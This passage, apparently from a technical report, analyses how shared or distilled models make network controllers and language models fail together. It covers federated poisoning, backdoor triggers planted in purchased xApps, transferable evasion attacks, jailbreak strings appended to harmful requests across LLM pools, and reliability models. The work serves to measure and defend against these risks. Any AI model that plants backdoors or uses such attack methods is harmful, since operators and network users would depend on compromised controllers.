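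In *Intelligent Attacks and Defense Methods in Federated Learning-enabled Energy-Efficient Wireless Networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested the same proportion of attackers in a simulated network. Twenty small base stations each ran a model that chose among active, sleep and deep-sleep modes, and a larger, always-on station averaged the models. The attacker controlled three of the 20 small stations.

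| What the three stations did | Change in network throughput | Change in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed the rewards in about 5% of their training records | −10.2% | −3.9% |
| Submitted artificial weights that resembled real ones | −36.5% | −28.7% |
| Trained for bad results while staying close to the shared weights | −69.3% | −79.5% |

Those three stations are 15% of the 20. If the stations carried roughly similar traffic, losing all traffic at those three would explain only a small part of a 69.3% fall, so most of the damage must have occurred at honest stations that had received the poisoned model.

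Differences between stations offer little protection, because every station starts the next round with the same weights. They can even help the attacker. When Zhang and colleagues gave all the stations identical traffic, the poisoned models differed clearly from the honest ones. With more realistic, uneven traffic, the honest models also differed from one another, so the poisoned ones were hard to identify. A server that rejects unusual updates may then reject the update from an honest station with unusual customers.

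This weakens defences that rely on similarity. Krum, one such defence, replaces the shared model with whichever submitted model is closest to the others. It made almost no difference against the artificial weights, and against the most damaging attack it restored throughput to 74.6% of normal at best. *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar weakness outside communication networks. Its attack changes the direction of the combined update instead of making it as large as possible, and badly corrupted training even under averaging rules designed to tolerate malicious participants. However, the attacker had to know which rule the server used. A defence that combines several policies also resisted the attack under stated assumptions.

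The best defence in the base-station simulation leaves the final decision to each station. A station keeps its own model beside a copy of the shared one and compares their choices on local data. If they differ by more than a threshold Θ, it stops learning from the shared copy. This restored throughput to 95.3% of normal against the artificial weights, and to almost normal against the most damaging attack. Zhang and colleagues also derive a limit on the probability that a poisoned model makes an honest station choose a worse action:

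P ≤ Θ / E

where E is the average difference between the models that an attacker needs in order to change a choice. The result assumes that a station's own data would eventually teach it the best action. A lower threshold gives more protection, but also makes a station reject more of what honest stations have learned. The defence works by giving up part of the sharing, since the stations no longer all run the same weights.

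### A backdoor in a bought-in policy

An operator that buys a finished policy has no part in training it. Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026) say in *ORAN-DEFEND* that few operators can afford to train high-performing policies themselves, and that this drives a growing market in pretrained xApps from suppliers and open repositories. They give no figures for the market's size, but most operators in the survey by van der Lande and colleagues expected to license rApps as an online service, which suggests that many will depend on outside suppliers.

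In their threat model, a malicious supplier trains a policy that acts like an expert under normal conditions. When a trigger appears in the telemetry, it takes a harmful action. If s is the true state of the network, the policy receives

s† = s + f(history)

where f is the trigger, which may depend on earlier measurements. The network itself is still in state s, so the controller responds to conditions that don't exist.

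The attack requires access at two separate times. During training, the attacker must be able to alter the observations, rewards or stored experience that the policy learns from. Later, someone must insert the trigger into the live measurements. An intruder could alter the training data without the supplier's knowledge, so the attack doesn't require a dishonest supplier.

Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors in a small xApp using four published methods. The xApp took eight measurements over 20 time steps as input and chose whether to maintain service or degrade it. When the trigger altered the measurements the xApp normally relied on, the policies from three of the methods degraded service every time. The experiment used recorded telemetry and only two actions, so it is better evidence that a trigger can control a policy than that it could bring down a network. Uddin and colleagues also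 cite a study by Lacava and colleagues (2025), which showed on a real open-network testbed that planting such a backdoor is practical, and they propose a filter to remove triggers from telemetry.

Copies of the model respond alike to a backdoor trigger for the same reason they respond alike to an evasion attack. A backdoor is likely to be more dependable, because the attacker chooses both the trigger and the response instead of having to find a weakness that training happened to leave. The supplier then distributes the backdoor to every customer.

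Routine checks may not find a backdoor in the shared model. A digital signature proves only that the file hasn't changed since the supplier signed it, and matching hashes would only confirm that every site has the same backdoor. The controller would perform very well in a trial with ordinary inputs, because they don't contain the trigger. The buyer often receives a sealed program and can neither inspect nor retrain it. Separate telemetry still helps, because the attacker must deliver the trigger to each source. A policy with independently trained weights should not respond to a trigger it wasn't trained on, though this is much less certain if it shares a base model with the backdoored policy.

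### Attacks on the example network

The inventory of the example network lists the telemetry source and the model separately, but an evasion attack or a backdoor needs both a weakness in the model and telemetry that the attacker can alter. These attacks therefore threaten only the controllers that share the weakness and receive that telemetry. Poisoning does not require access to live telemetry. The table assumes the worst case, in which every controller that an attack can reach fails.

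| Weakness | Attacker's access to live telemetry | Controllers within reach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in A 3.1 | Collector 1 | 20 | holds, with nothing to spare |
| Weakness inherited from M | Collector 1 | 40 | remaining 60 overload |
| Weakness inherited from M | Collector 2 | 20, if distillation passed it on | holds, with nothing to spare |
| Weakness inherited from M | Both collectors | 60, if distillation passed it on | remaining 40 overload |
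| Poisoned data in set P | None | 40, or 60 if supplier C also used P | all the others overload |

If the operator moved supplier B's controllers from collector 1 to a third, independent collector, an attacker with access to one collector could reach only 20 controllers through M. This would require no new model, but it would do nothing about the poisoned data.

### When an attacker disturbs only part of a team

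When controllers learn to cooperate, an attacker may also be able to harm the whole team through a few of its members. Researchers have mostly studied this risk in games and simulated warehouses.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested attacks on 22 cooperative multi-agent tasks. The attacks give teammates conflicting information, so that two agents that must catch one target together go to different places. A universal perturbation instead pushes many copies of a model into similar errors. In one version of the attack, the attacker reads and alters the agents' observations but never sees their actions. In the other, the attacker alters the observations but cannot read them.

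The version that reads observations remained strong when it disturbed at least half of the team, and observations from only 1,000 time steps were enough to prepare it. Andam and colleagues found that the team's score fell further when the attacker chose the agents whose observations fitted best with everyone else's, rather than choosing at random. The extra drop averaged 11.5 percentage points in a food-gathering game and about 6 points in the warehouse and combat tasks. Some teams finished their task but took much longer, in the worst case nearly four times as long.

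An attacker with more knowledge may need to disturb fewer agents at a time. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that selects one agent at each time step and alters its observation so that it takes a damaging action. Across eight environments, this attack usually did more harm than four existing methods. However, the attacker could control the agents' actions directly while preparing the attack, which would be very hard to arrange in an operator's network. The attacker also needs access to more than one agent's observations, because the selected agent can change at each step. A shared telemetry collector would give an attacker that access.

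These results probably exaggerate the danger for most cells. Scores fell fastest in games where agents can collect food only if all of them act at once. A cell depends mainly on its neighbours, so bad decisions at a few sites should usually do only local damage unless the displaced traffic overloads other cells. The experiments also don't compare teams that share weights with teams that don't, so they can't show how much a shared model adds to the loss.

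### From one application to many live controllers

None of these studies disturbed many live controllers through one shared model. Gajjar and colleagues attacked one application at a time, and only the jamming detector ran on real radio equipment. Zhang and colleagues came closest, with 20 controllers and one averaged model, but they simulated the network.

Their result is still strong evidence that shared training can spread damage to honest sites, because the averaging works the same way in a real network. The evidence for simultaneous evasion is weaker, because it uses one model's errors on many inputs to predict how many copies would behave, and none of these studies counted how many copies failed together. An operator could count them without risking a live network by using the same emulator as Gajjar and colleagues. It can model hundreds of cells, which is enough to run 40 copies of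 a power-saving model, alter the data from one collector and count how many copies switch off busy cells in the same interval.

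## Testing whether different models share a weakness

In the example network, suppliers A to E each provide a different model for 20 controllers. Suppose an engineer tests each model separately on the same 100 altered inputs, and each makes a harmful decision on 10 of them, for a score of 90%. If all five fail on the same 10 inputs, an attacker can stop all 100 controllers with any one of those inputs. If each fails on a different 10, no single input stops more than 20 controllers, and the network keeps running. The scores are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to compare which inputs each model fails on.

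### Transfer tables

In a transfer table, each row is a model on which the tester builds attacks, and each column is a model that then receives them. The entry in row i and column j is the share of attacks built on model i that succeed against model j. This invented table covers three of the suppliers:

| Attacks built on | Success against A | Against B | Against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 70% | 15% |
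| B | 40% | 85% | 10% |
| D | 20% | 15% | 95% |

In the table, the models from suppliers A and B, which both descend from M, share far more weaknesses with each other than with D's model. Attacks built on A's model often work on B's, but attacks built on B's work less often on A's, so the tester needs to try both directions.

Several 2026 studies compare attacks across intrusion detectors, which classify network traffic as normal or hostile. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) ran three detectors on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. One used decision trees and the other two were neural networks of different designs, but all three learned from the same data. The attacking program sent probes to search a machine for open connections, and learned from the detector's verdicts how to vary their timing, type and size. The detectors caught at least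 91% of ordinary scans. But even when the program had access only to a detector's verdicts and not its inputs, an average of 84% to 98% of its probes got past by the end of training, depending on the detector.

Their experiment also shows how a test can exaggerate what models have in common. In this setting, with two of the three random seeds, the program sent the same sequence of probes to all three detectors, even though two of the detectors gave it different rewards on 22% of the probes. The software had started each run from the same random numbers, so the three matching attacks are one discovery tried on three detectors rather than three independent discoveries of the same weakness.

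In *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, Alatawi (2026) built eight kinds of attack on one neural network and tried them on 15 detectors. The three most effective kinds had median success rates of 0.82 to 0.88. Two others averaged 0.53 and 0.47, and some did worse still. A tester who had used only the weakest kinds would have concluded that the detectors had little in common. Combining the best detectors gave little protection. Attacks still succeeded 55% or 60% of the time when the detectors were combined by vote, depending on the voting method, and 52% of the time when a further model was trained to combine their outputs. However, Alatawi altered recorded features of the traffic, and an attacker who has to send real packets has less freedom.

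Detectors trained by reinforcement learning, as many network controllers are, can also share weaknesses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built universal perturbations on four such detectors, which differed in size or training method. They report in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* that perturbations built on one detector still worked on another.

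Transfer can be much weaker in other fields. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) tested models that compare aerial or satellite images taken at different times. Most attacks lost most of their effect on another model. The highest transfer rate, 26.59%, was between two models with the same type of encoder, the part that turns an image into a numerical summary. The rate in the opposite direction was 12.76%. This is some evidence that models with the same type of component share weaknesses, though the experiment did not isolate the encoder as the cause. Because results differ so much between fields, an operator has to measure the transfer rate between its own models.

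### Counting the attacks needed to break a pool

A transfer table covers attacks built on one model at a time. An attacker can also design one input to mislead several models at once, or prepare a few inputs that together cover the whole network. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for such attacks in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. It is the smallest number of distinct inputs that together compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

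Let the pool contain M models, and let x be an ordinary input. The attacker may replace x with any altered version x′ within a set limit. C(x′) is the set of models that give an unsafe output on x′. For a chosen share 1 − δ of the pool, systemic adversarial robustness is

SAR = (1/M) × min |V|, such that the sets C(x′) for all x′ in V together contain at least (1 − δ)M models

where V is a collection of altered inputs and |V| is the number of inputs in it. A model counts as compromised if at least one input in V misleads it. The lowest possible value is 1/M, when one input is enough. The value is 1 if the attacker needs a separate input for every model in the pool, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also assign 1 when no collection of inputs can reach the chosen share. A tester should report these two outcomes separately, because an attacker can still break the pool in one of them. The measure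 applies to one starting input, so the tester repeats it for many and takes the average.

Suppose a pool has six models and the attacker has only three useful inputs:

| Input | Models it compromises |
|---|---|
| P | 1, 2, 3 |
| Q | 4, 5, 6 |
| R | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

P and Q together compromise all six models and no single input does, so the SAR for the whole pool is 2/6, or 0.33. R alone compromises two thirds of the pool, so the SAR for that fraction is 1/6, or 0.17. In a pool where six different inputs each compromise one model, the SAR is 1 for the whole pool and 4/6 for two thirds of it. An attacker can break every model in either pool, so testing only whether each model can be broken would give the same result for both.

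Finding the fewest altered inputs that together compromise every model is a form of the set-cover problem, which involves choosing the fewest sets that together contain every required item. Here the items are models, and each altered input corresponds to the set of models it compromises. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. It is even harder for a tester, who starts without a list of sets and discovers each one only by running an attack.

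Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore estimate the answer with a greedy method, which makes the best choice it can find at each step and never revises it:

1. Search for one input that compromises as many of the remaining models as possible.
2. Keep that input and remove the models it compromises.
3. Repeat until the removed models make up the chosen share of the pool.

If the search finds no input that works on any remaining model, the method attacks one of them alone. If that fails too, it sets the model aside.

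In the six-model example, the greedy method picks R first because R compromises four models. No single input compromises both of the remaining models, 1 and 6, so the method adds P and Q. It reports three inputs when two would have been enough.

A theorem limits this error. Let k* be the true minimum number of inputs, k̂ the number the greedy method finds, and τ the number of models the attacker has to compromise. Let α measure the quality of the search. If α = 0.5, each search finds an input that compromises at least half as many of the remaining models as the best possible input would. Then

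k* ≤ k̂ ≤ (1 + ln τ / α) k*

If k* inputs can cover the r models still needed, at least one of those inputs covers r/k* or more. The search finds an input that covers at least α times that many. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − α/k* times the previous number of models still needed, and after roughly (k*/α) ln τ steps fewer than one is left.

In the example, τ = 6. With a perfect search, α = 1 and the factor in brackets is about 2.8. The greedy method found three inputs, so the true minimum is at least 3/2.8, or about 1.07. Since the minimum is a whole number, it must be at least two. With α = 0.5, the factor is about 4.6 and the lower limit drops below one, so the tester can no longer rule out a single input that breaks everything.

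In practice the tester doesn't know α. Even for one model, deciding whether any successful attack exists is NP-hard in general. The estimate can be too high but never too low, because the true minimum can't exceed the number of inputs the tester found. A weak search or an unlucky greedy choice therefore makes the pool look safer than it is.

### Pools of digit classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on models that recognise handwritten digits. They built three pools of 20 models:

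| Pool | What differed between the models | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Low diversity | Random starting weights only | 98.0% |
| Medium diversity | Also the sampling of training data, distortions added to the images, and other training settings | 98.3% |
| High diversity | Also the design: 16 convolutional networks and 4 simpler ones | 99.2% |

A model counted as compromised when an altered image changed its answer. The tightest limit highlighted in the paper allowed each pixel to change by 5% of its full range. Under that limit, the high-diversity pool was substantially more robust than the other two, and it kept an advantage under looser limits. Varying both design and training therefore seems to have helped more than varying training alone. But the high-diversity pool was also the most accurate, and its models may have been harder to attack individually. If so, the gap between the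 pools overstates the benefit of diversity.

Their next experiment dealt with this problem better. They trained the 20 high-diversity models further on 240,000 digit images labeled by a single teacher model. The number of attacks needed to compromise 85% of the pool fell substantially, while the success rate against individual models barely changed. Learning from a common teacher had made the models' weaknesses overlap more.

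### Weaknesses that pass from teacher to student

The inventory groups supplier C's controllers with those that run models adapted from M, because C trained its model on M's outputs. Whether they belong in that group depends on how many of M's weaknesses a model picks up from such training.

A student model can pick up a specific fault from its teacher. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025), the teacher was a small language model that had learned to write "tha" in place of "the". Its students produced "tha" more often than comparison models did, and the effect grew as training gave more weight to the teacher's outputs.

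A student model inherits its teacher's strengths less reliably than its weaknesses. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) reports that a teacher that is more resistant to attack can fail to make its student more resistant. Resistance transferred best when many of the attacks built on the student also fooled the teacher. Supplier C therefore can't rely on tests of M to show that its own model is safe.

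Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested larger models by fine-tuning pools of language models on the written reasoning of a common teacher. The medium pool had six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and the large pool had eight from five developers. They trained both pools on outputs of DeepSeek-R1 and then of Anthropic's Claude Opus. The attacker added a short string to a harmful request, and a model counted as compromised if a separate classifier judged its answer harmful. The table shows the mean number of attacks needed over 100 requests, with the figures for half the pool rounded to two decimal places.

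| Pool and share to compromise | Before fine-tuning | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, all 6 models | 3.258 | 3.072 | 1.728 |
| Medium, half | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| Large, all 8 models | 5.408 | 4.072 | 3.824 |
| Large, half | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |

The number fell at each stage in both pools, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-R1 caused most of the drop in the large pool and Claude Opus caused most of it in the medium pool, so neither teacher was consistently worse. Other attack search methods showed the same trend. The rows for half the pool are most relevant to a network that fails well before it loses every controller. In the medium pool, one attack was usually enough to compromise half the models even before they had a common teacher, perhaps because most of them came from one family.

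These results are weaker evidence of inheritance than the digit experiment, because fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. If every model becomes easier to break, the attacker needs fewer inputs even if the models have no more in common than before. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues measured both effects in a third pool, of ten small language models. After fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, SAR for 85% of the pool fell by 15.0% and individual robustness fell by 5.3%. Overlapping weaknesses are a plausible explanation for the larger drop in SAR, but the researchers compared the models only with their own earlier versions. Comparing them with models fine-tuned on several unrelated teachers would have separated the effect of sharing a teacher from the effect of fine-tuning.

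The evidence justifies keeping supplier C's controllers in M's group until a test shows otherwise, but not assuming that every attack on M would also work on C.

### Shared mistakes without an attacker

Models can also fail together on inputs that nobody has altered, such as the measurements from an unusual storm. Raw agreement between models is a poor guide to this risk, because two accurate models agree most of the time simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with what independent models of the same accuracy would show:

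κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The value is 0 for models that agree no more than independent ones would, and 1 for models that always agree. The full version of the measure uses the probability each model assigns to every answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Suppose two controllers each choose between leaving a cell on and switching it off, and each is right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of inputs and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 92%, then κ = 0.10/0.18, or about 0.56, and both are wrong on 6% of inputs, six times as many as if their errors were independent.

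*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes joint failure from error agreement. Joint failure is the probability that both models are wrong when at least one is. For these two controllers it is 6/14, or 43%, compared with about 5% if their errors were independent. Error agreement is the probability that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It matters for controllers with more than two actions because different errors can have different effects. Switching off a busy cell and leaving an idle cell running are both wrong, but only the first sends traffic to neighbouring cells.

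Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured error agreement for hundreds of language models on multiple-choice questions:

| Data set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

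On the Hugging Face data, error agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and about 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. They found a similar pattern in 20 models that rated how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its group. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

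Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related. An operator compiling an inventory could look for similarly high agreement on wrong answers when suppliers won't disclose their base models.

Models' errors can be highly correlated even when the models don't share a weakness. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 forecasting questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, and found a mean correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Part of this correlation comes from how Spiro measured error. He subtracted the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, from each forecast, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have identical errors without sharing any particular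 belief. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found other misleading patterns in the multiple-choice answers of 24 models. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern in their errors was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small model. Within one model, errors on different questions seemed linked when all the questions shared a random seed or example answers.

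These corrections reduce the apparent overlap, but they don't remove the link that Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues found between accuracy and similar mistakes. An operator that buys the best language model from each of several companies may therefore get less diversity than it expects. Agents that work together can add to the problem. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) found in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* that mixing models within a team did not noticeably reduce shared failures.

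### Running the test on controllers

The pool should contain one copy of every distinct model in the inventory, including any learned fallback. The operator then defines failure by its effect on the network, because counting every changed output would include many harmless mistakes. For a power-saving controller, failure might mean switching off a cell that is using more than half its capacity.

The attacker in the test should be able to alter only what a real attacker could, and the altered measurements should be consistent with one another. In a study of intrusion detectors, Zhang and colleagues changed quantities such as packet counts and connection duration, then recalculated every rate and average that depended on them. For a cell, the number of connected phones, the load and the throughput would also have to be consistent with one another.

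Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues gave all the models in a pool the same starting input. Controllers at different sites receive different inputs, so the operator should search for universal perturbations, which work across many inputs. The operator could reasonably count a model as compromised if the perturbation causes a failure on at least half of a set of recorded inputs that the search did not use. Inputs from busy evenings and quiet nights should be in separate sets, because an attack that works only in the evening could still affect most cells when they are busiest.

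The operator can then fill in a transfer table, run the greedy search on the whole pool, and repeat both with different random seeds. It should also replay ordinary telemetry from past storms, large events and equipment faults to find joint failures that can happen without an attacker.

The original measure gives every model equal weight, but an operator needs to count the controllers affected. The example network can lose 20 controllers, so it survives an input that compromises one supplier's model but not one that compromises any two. If the search finds no input that works on two models, an attacker must prepare two separate perturbations and deliver both at once. This is harder but still possible, so a high SAR indicates better protection against a single attack or accident than against a patient attacker.

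Because a weak attack makes the pool look safer, the operator should check the attack before trusting a result that shows no shared weakness. One way is to add a second version of a model already in the pool, with slightly different weights. If attacks built on one version rarely work on the other, they are probably too weak to reveal anything about less closely related models. Alatawi's results are also a good reason to use several kinds of attack. The strongest attacks often use a model's weights, but suppliers may provide only a sealed program. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues ran one joint attack that used only the models' answers, so sealed programs can be tested, but failure to find a shared weakness this way would be weaker evidence that none exists.

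None of the published pools consisted of network controllers. The intrusion detectors come closest because they take network measurements as input, but they only classify traffic. A controller's decision changes the network and therefore its own next input, and this feedback may correct a mistake or make it worse. The operator should therefore rerun the most damaging perturbations in an emulator. The operator should also repeat the whole test whenever a supplier replaces a model.

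## Calculating the chance that many controllers fail together

Each controller in the example network has a 1% chance of failing in any given month, and the network goes down if 21 or more fail. How often it goes down depends on how the failures cluster, and can range from never to once every 21 months.

### Independent failures and common ones

If the controllers fail independently, the number of failures in a month, K, follows the binomial distribution:

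P(K = k) = (100 choose k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k)

(100 choose k) is the number of possible groups of k controllers, 0.01^k is the chance that every controller in one such group fails, and the last factor is the chance that all the others keep running. The formula gives a 37% chance of no failures in a month, 37% of one, 18% of two, 6% of three and about 2% of four or more.

For k = 21, there are about 2.0 × 10²¹ possible groups of 21 controllers. The chance that all the controllers in a particular group fail is 10⁻⁴², and the chance that the other 79 keep running is 0.45. The product of these three numbers is 9.2 × 10⁻²². Adding the terms for 22 to 100 failures barely changes it, so the chance of losing the network is about one in 10²¹ each month.

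Now suppose that every failure comes from a flaw in one model that all 100 controllers run, and that the flaw always affects all of them. The network then goes down in 1% of months, or about once every eight years.

### The beta-factor model

Most systems lie somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers usually describe them with the beta-factor model, which splits each component's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from causes that disable the whole group at once, and the rest occur independently. If p is the chance that one component fails, then

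p = βp + (1 − β)p

With p = 1% and β = 10%, the common part is 0.1% and the independent part is 0.9%. The chance that all 100 controllers fail in the same month is therefore about 0.1%.

| β | Chance of losing the network in a month | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10⁻²¹ | effectively never |
| 1% | 0.01% | 830 years |
| 10% | 0.1% | 83 years |
| 50% | 0.5% | 17 years |
| 100% | 1% | 8 years |

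Even the smallest fraction in the table multiplies the risk by about 10¹⁷. Independent failures contribute almost nothing, so making each controller more reliable helps only if it also removes common causes. More headroom doesn't help in this model, because a common cause stops every controller.

### Where engineers get the fraction

One way to estimate β is to count past failures. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They separated independent failures from those in which several items of the same type failed from one root cause within a limited time. The values they suggested for β ranged from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers. An industry handbook had assumed 5% to 7%, so earlier calculations had probably been too optimistic.

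Estimating β, the fraction of failures that belong to common-cause events, takes some judgement even with failure records. Of 279 dangerous hidden failures in shutdown valves, 68 (24%) belonged to such events. Hauge and colleagues suggested a β of only 12%, presumably because many of the events disabled only a few valves, while the β model assumes that each event disables all of them. Some installations also recorded no common-cause failures for a type of equipment that often failed together at others.

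Engineers without records can use the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. They answer questions about the system's design and operation, then convert the total score into a value of β. In *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, Govardhan Rao (2026) objects that the questions reflect the technology of the time when experts wrote them, and that the result is often too high. Heَalso found that most common-cause failures in railway safety data came from operation, although the standard emphasises defences in design.

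Neither method gives a figure for learned controllers, because there is no long record of their failures and the standard's method covers only hardware-related failures, in both IEC (2010) and its draft revision, IEC (2025). *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment, with higher values for components that share a design, environment or maintenance. Copies of one neural network share their design completely, so there is little reason to expect their value to fall in that range.

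Researchers who apply the model to language-model agents have had to assume a value for the common fraction. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, studied three language models that read hazard statements from web pages about chemicals and voted on the answer. They tried values from 0 to 100% and left measuring the true value to future work. With a voting program that never failed, the upper estimate of the system's failure probability rose only from 6.1% to 7.1% across that range. But they applied the fraction to the failures of the best model, which were rare, and most of the system's risk came from the two weaker models outvoting it. The choice of fraction has a much larger effect in a network of equally reliable controllers.

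*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* comes closest to measuring how often controllers that share a model would fail together. It covers 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same language model, they failed together on 90% of the missions on which either failed. If the two copies failed equally often, they shared about 95% of each copy's failures. Controllers in different towns would probably share a smaller percentage because they receive different measurements, whereas these agents worked on the same task and one depended on the other's output. An operator should therefore run the calculation with several values for this percentage, perhaps 1%, 10% and 50%, and be wary of any decision that depends on which value is correct.

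### Separately trained models

An engineer using the beta-factor model assumes that some failures are shared. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that shared failures are to be expected even when teams write programs independently, because some inputs are harder than others.

For network controllers, a version is a separately trained model. Copies of one weights file count as a single version. Let θ(x) be the share of all possible versions that fail on input x. If an operator picks two versions independently, the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in normal use gives

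P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E means the average and Var the variance. The second step only rearranges the definition of variance, Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². If the versions failed independently, the answer would be the first term alone. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

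Suppose that 1% of inputs defeat every version and the other 99% defeat none. Then E[θ] = 0.01 and E[θ²] = 0.01 × 1² = 0.01, so the variance is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. Two versions fail together on 1% of inputs, which is 100 times as often as independence predicts. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, also give the chance that the second version fails once the first has failed:

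P(second fails | first fails) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ]

In this case, the chance that the second version fails given that the first has failed is 0.01 + 0.99 = 1. The first failure shows that the input is one of the hard ones, on which the second version always fails too.

The effect can be large even when no input causes every version to fail. Eckhardt and Lee invented a case in which the average version failed on 2 inputs in 10,000 and the hardest inputs caused only 10% of versions to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five versions would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In their model, where failures were correlated, the vote needed 17 versions to do as well. In another case, some inputs caused more than half of all versions to fail, and adding versions could not reduce the vote's failure rate below a fixed level.

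Eckhardt and Lee had no data for estimating θ, but later experiments have found the excess of joint failures that their model predicts. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), which repeats a classic test by Knight and Leveson, ran 48 AI-written programs on a million inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

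Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If θ_A and θ_B describe methods A and B, then

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to have trouble with the same inputs, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the two methods fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose supplier D's models fail only in storms and supplier E's fail only when a stadium empties, and these conditions each account for 1% of inputs and never overlap. The covariance is then −0.0001, which cancels the first term, so the two never fail together.

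Popov and Littlewood still think the covariance is more likely to be zero or positive than negative. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the same reasoning to generative models that write and check software. If one underlying difficulty makes both models more likely to fail, the covariance can't be negative, and the same tasks may be difficult for models with similar training. Storms are probably hard for both D and E if neither was trained on much storm data.

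### Why figures for pairs are not enough

These formulas cover only two versions, but the example network fails when it loses 21 of its 100 controllers. Suppose each controller has its own separately trained model and all of them face one common condition each month. Every row below gives each controller the same 1% chance of failing.

| Share of conditions that are hard | Share of versions they defeat | Chance that a given pair fails | Chance that 21 or more fail |
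|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.01% | about 10⁻²¹ |
| 10% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.008% |
| 4% | 25% | 0.25% | 3.4% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 1% |

The chance that both controllers in a pair fail rises steadily down the table, but the risk to the network is highest when hard conditions make a quarter of the versions fail. A condition that makes every version fail causes 100 failures in a single outage, although 21 would be enough. If failures always came in groups of exactly 21, an outage could occur in one month out of 21, or 4.8% of months, while each controller still failed in only 1% of months. This is the highest possible outage rate, because the network averages one controller failure a month and each outage takes at least 21.

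The beta-factor model leaves out these partial failures. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* points out that several models can give the same failure probabilities for every pair of components but different ones for larger groups. With β = 10%, a given pair fails together in 0.108% of months. The network has 4,950 pairs, so an average of about 5.35 pairs fail per month. An outage involves at least 210 failing pairs, so outages can occur in at most 5.35/210, or about 2.5%, of months. The beta-factor model gives 0.1%, and measurements of pairs alone can't establish which figure is closer to the truth.

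*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* develops this kind of bound into a general method. The method finds the worst pattern of failures consistent with measurements of how often agents succeed or fail together. For a chain of four agents, increasing the number of measured quantities from ten to fourteen raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41%. The paper also proves that fitting a standard model of dependence can be worse than using no model, because if the model has the wrong shape, more data only narrows the estimate around a wrong value.

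### Errors that add up

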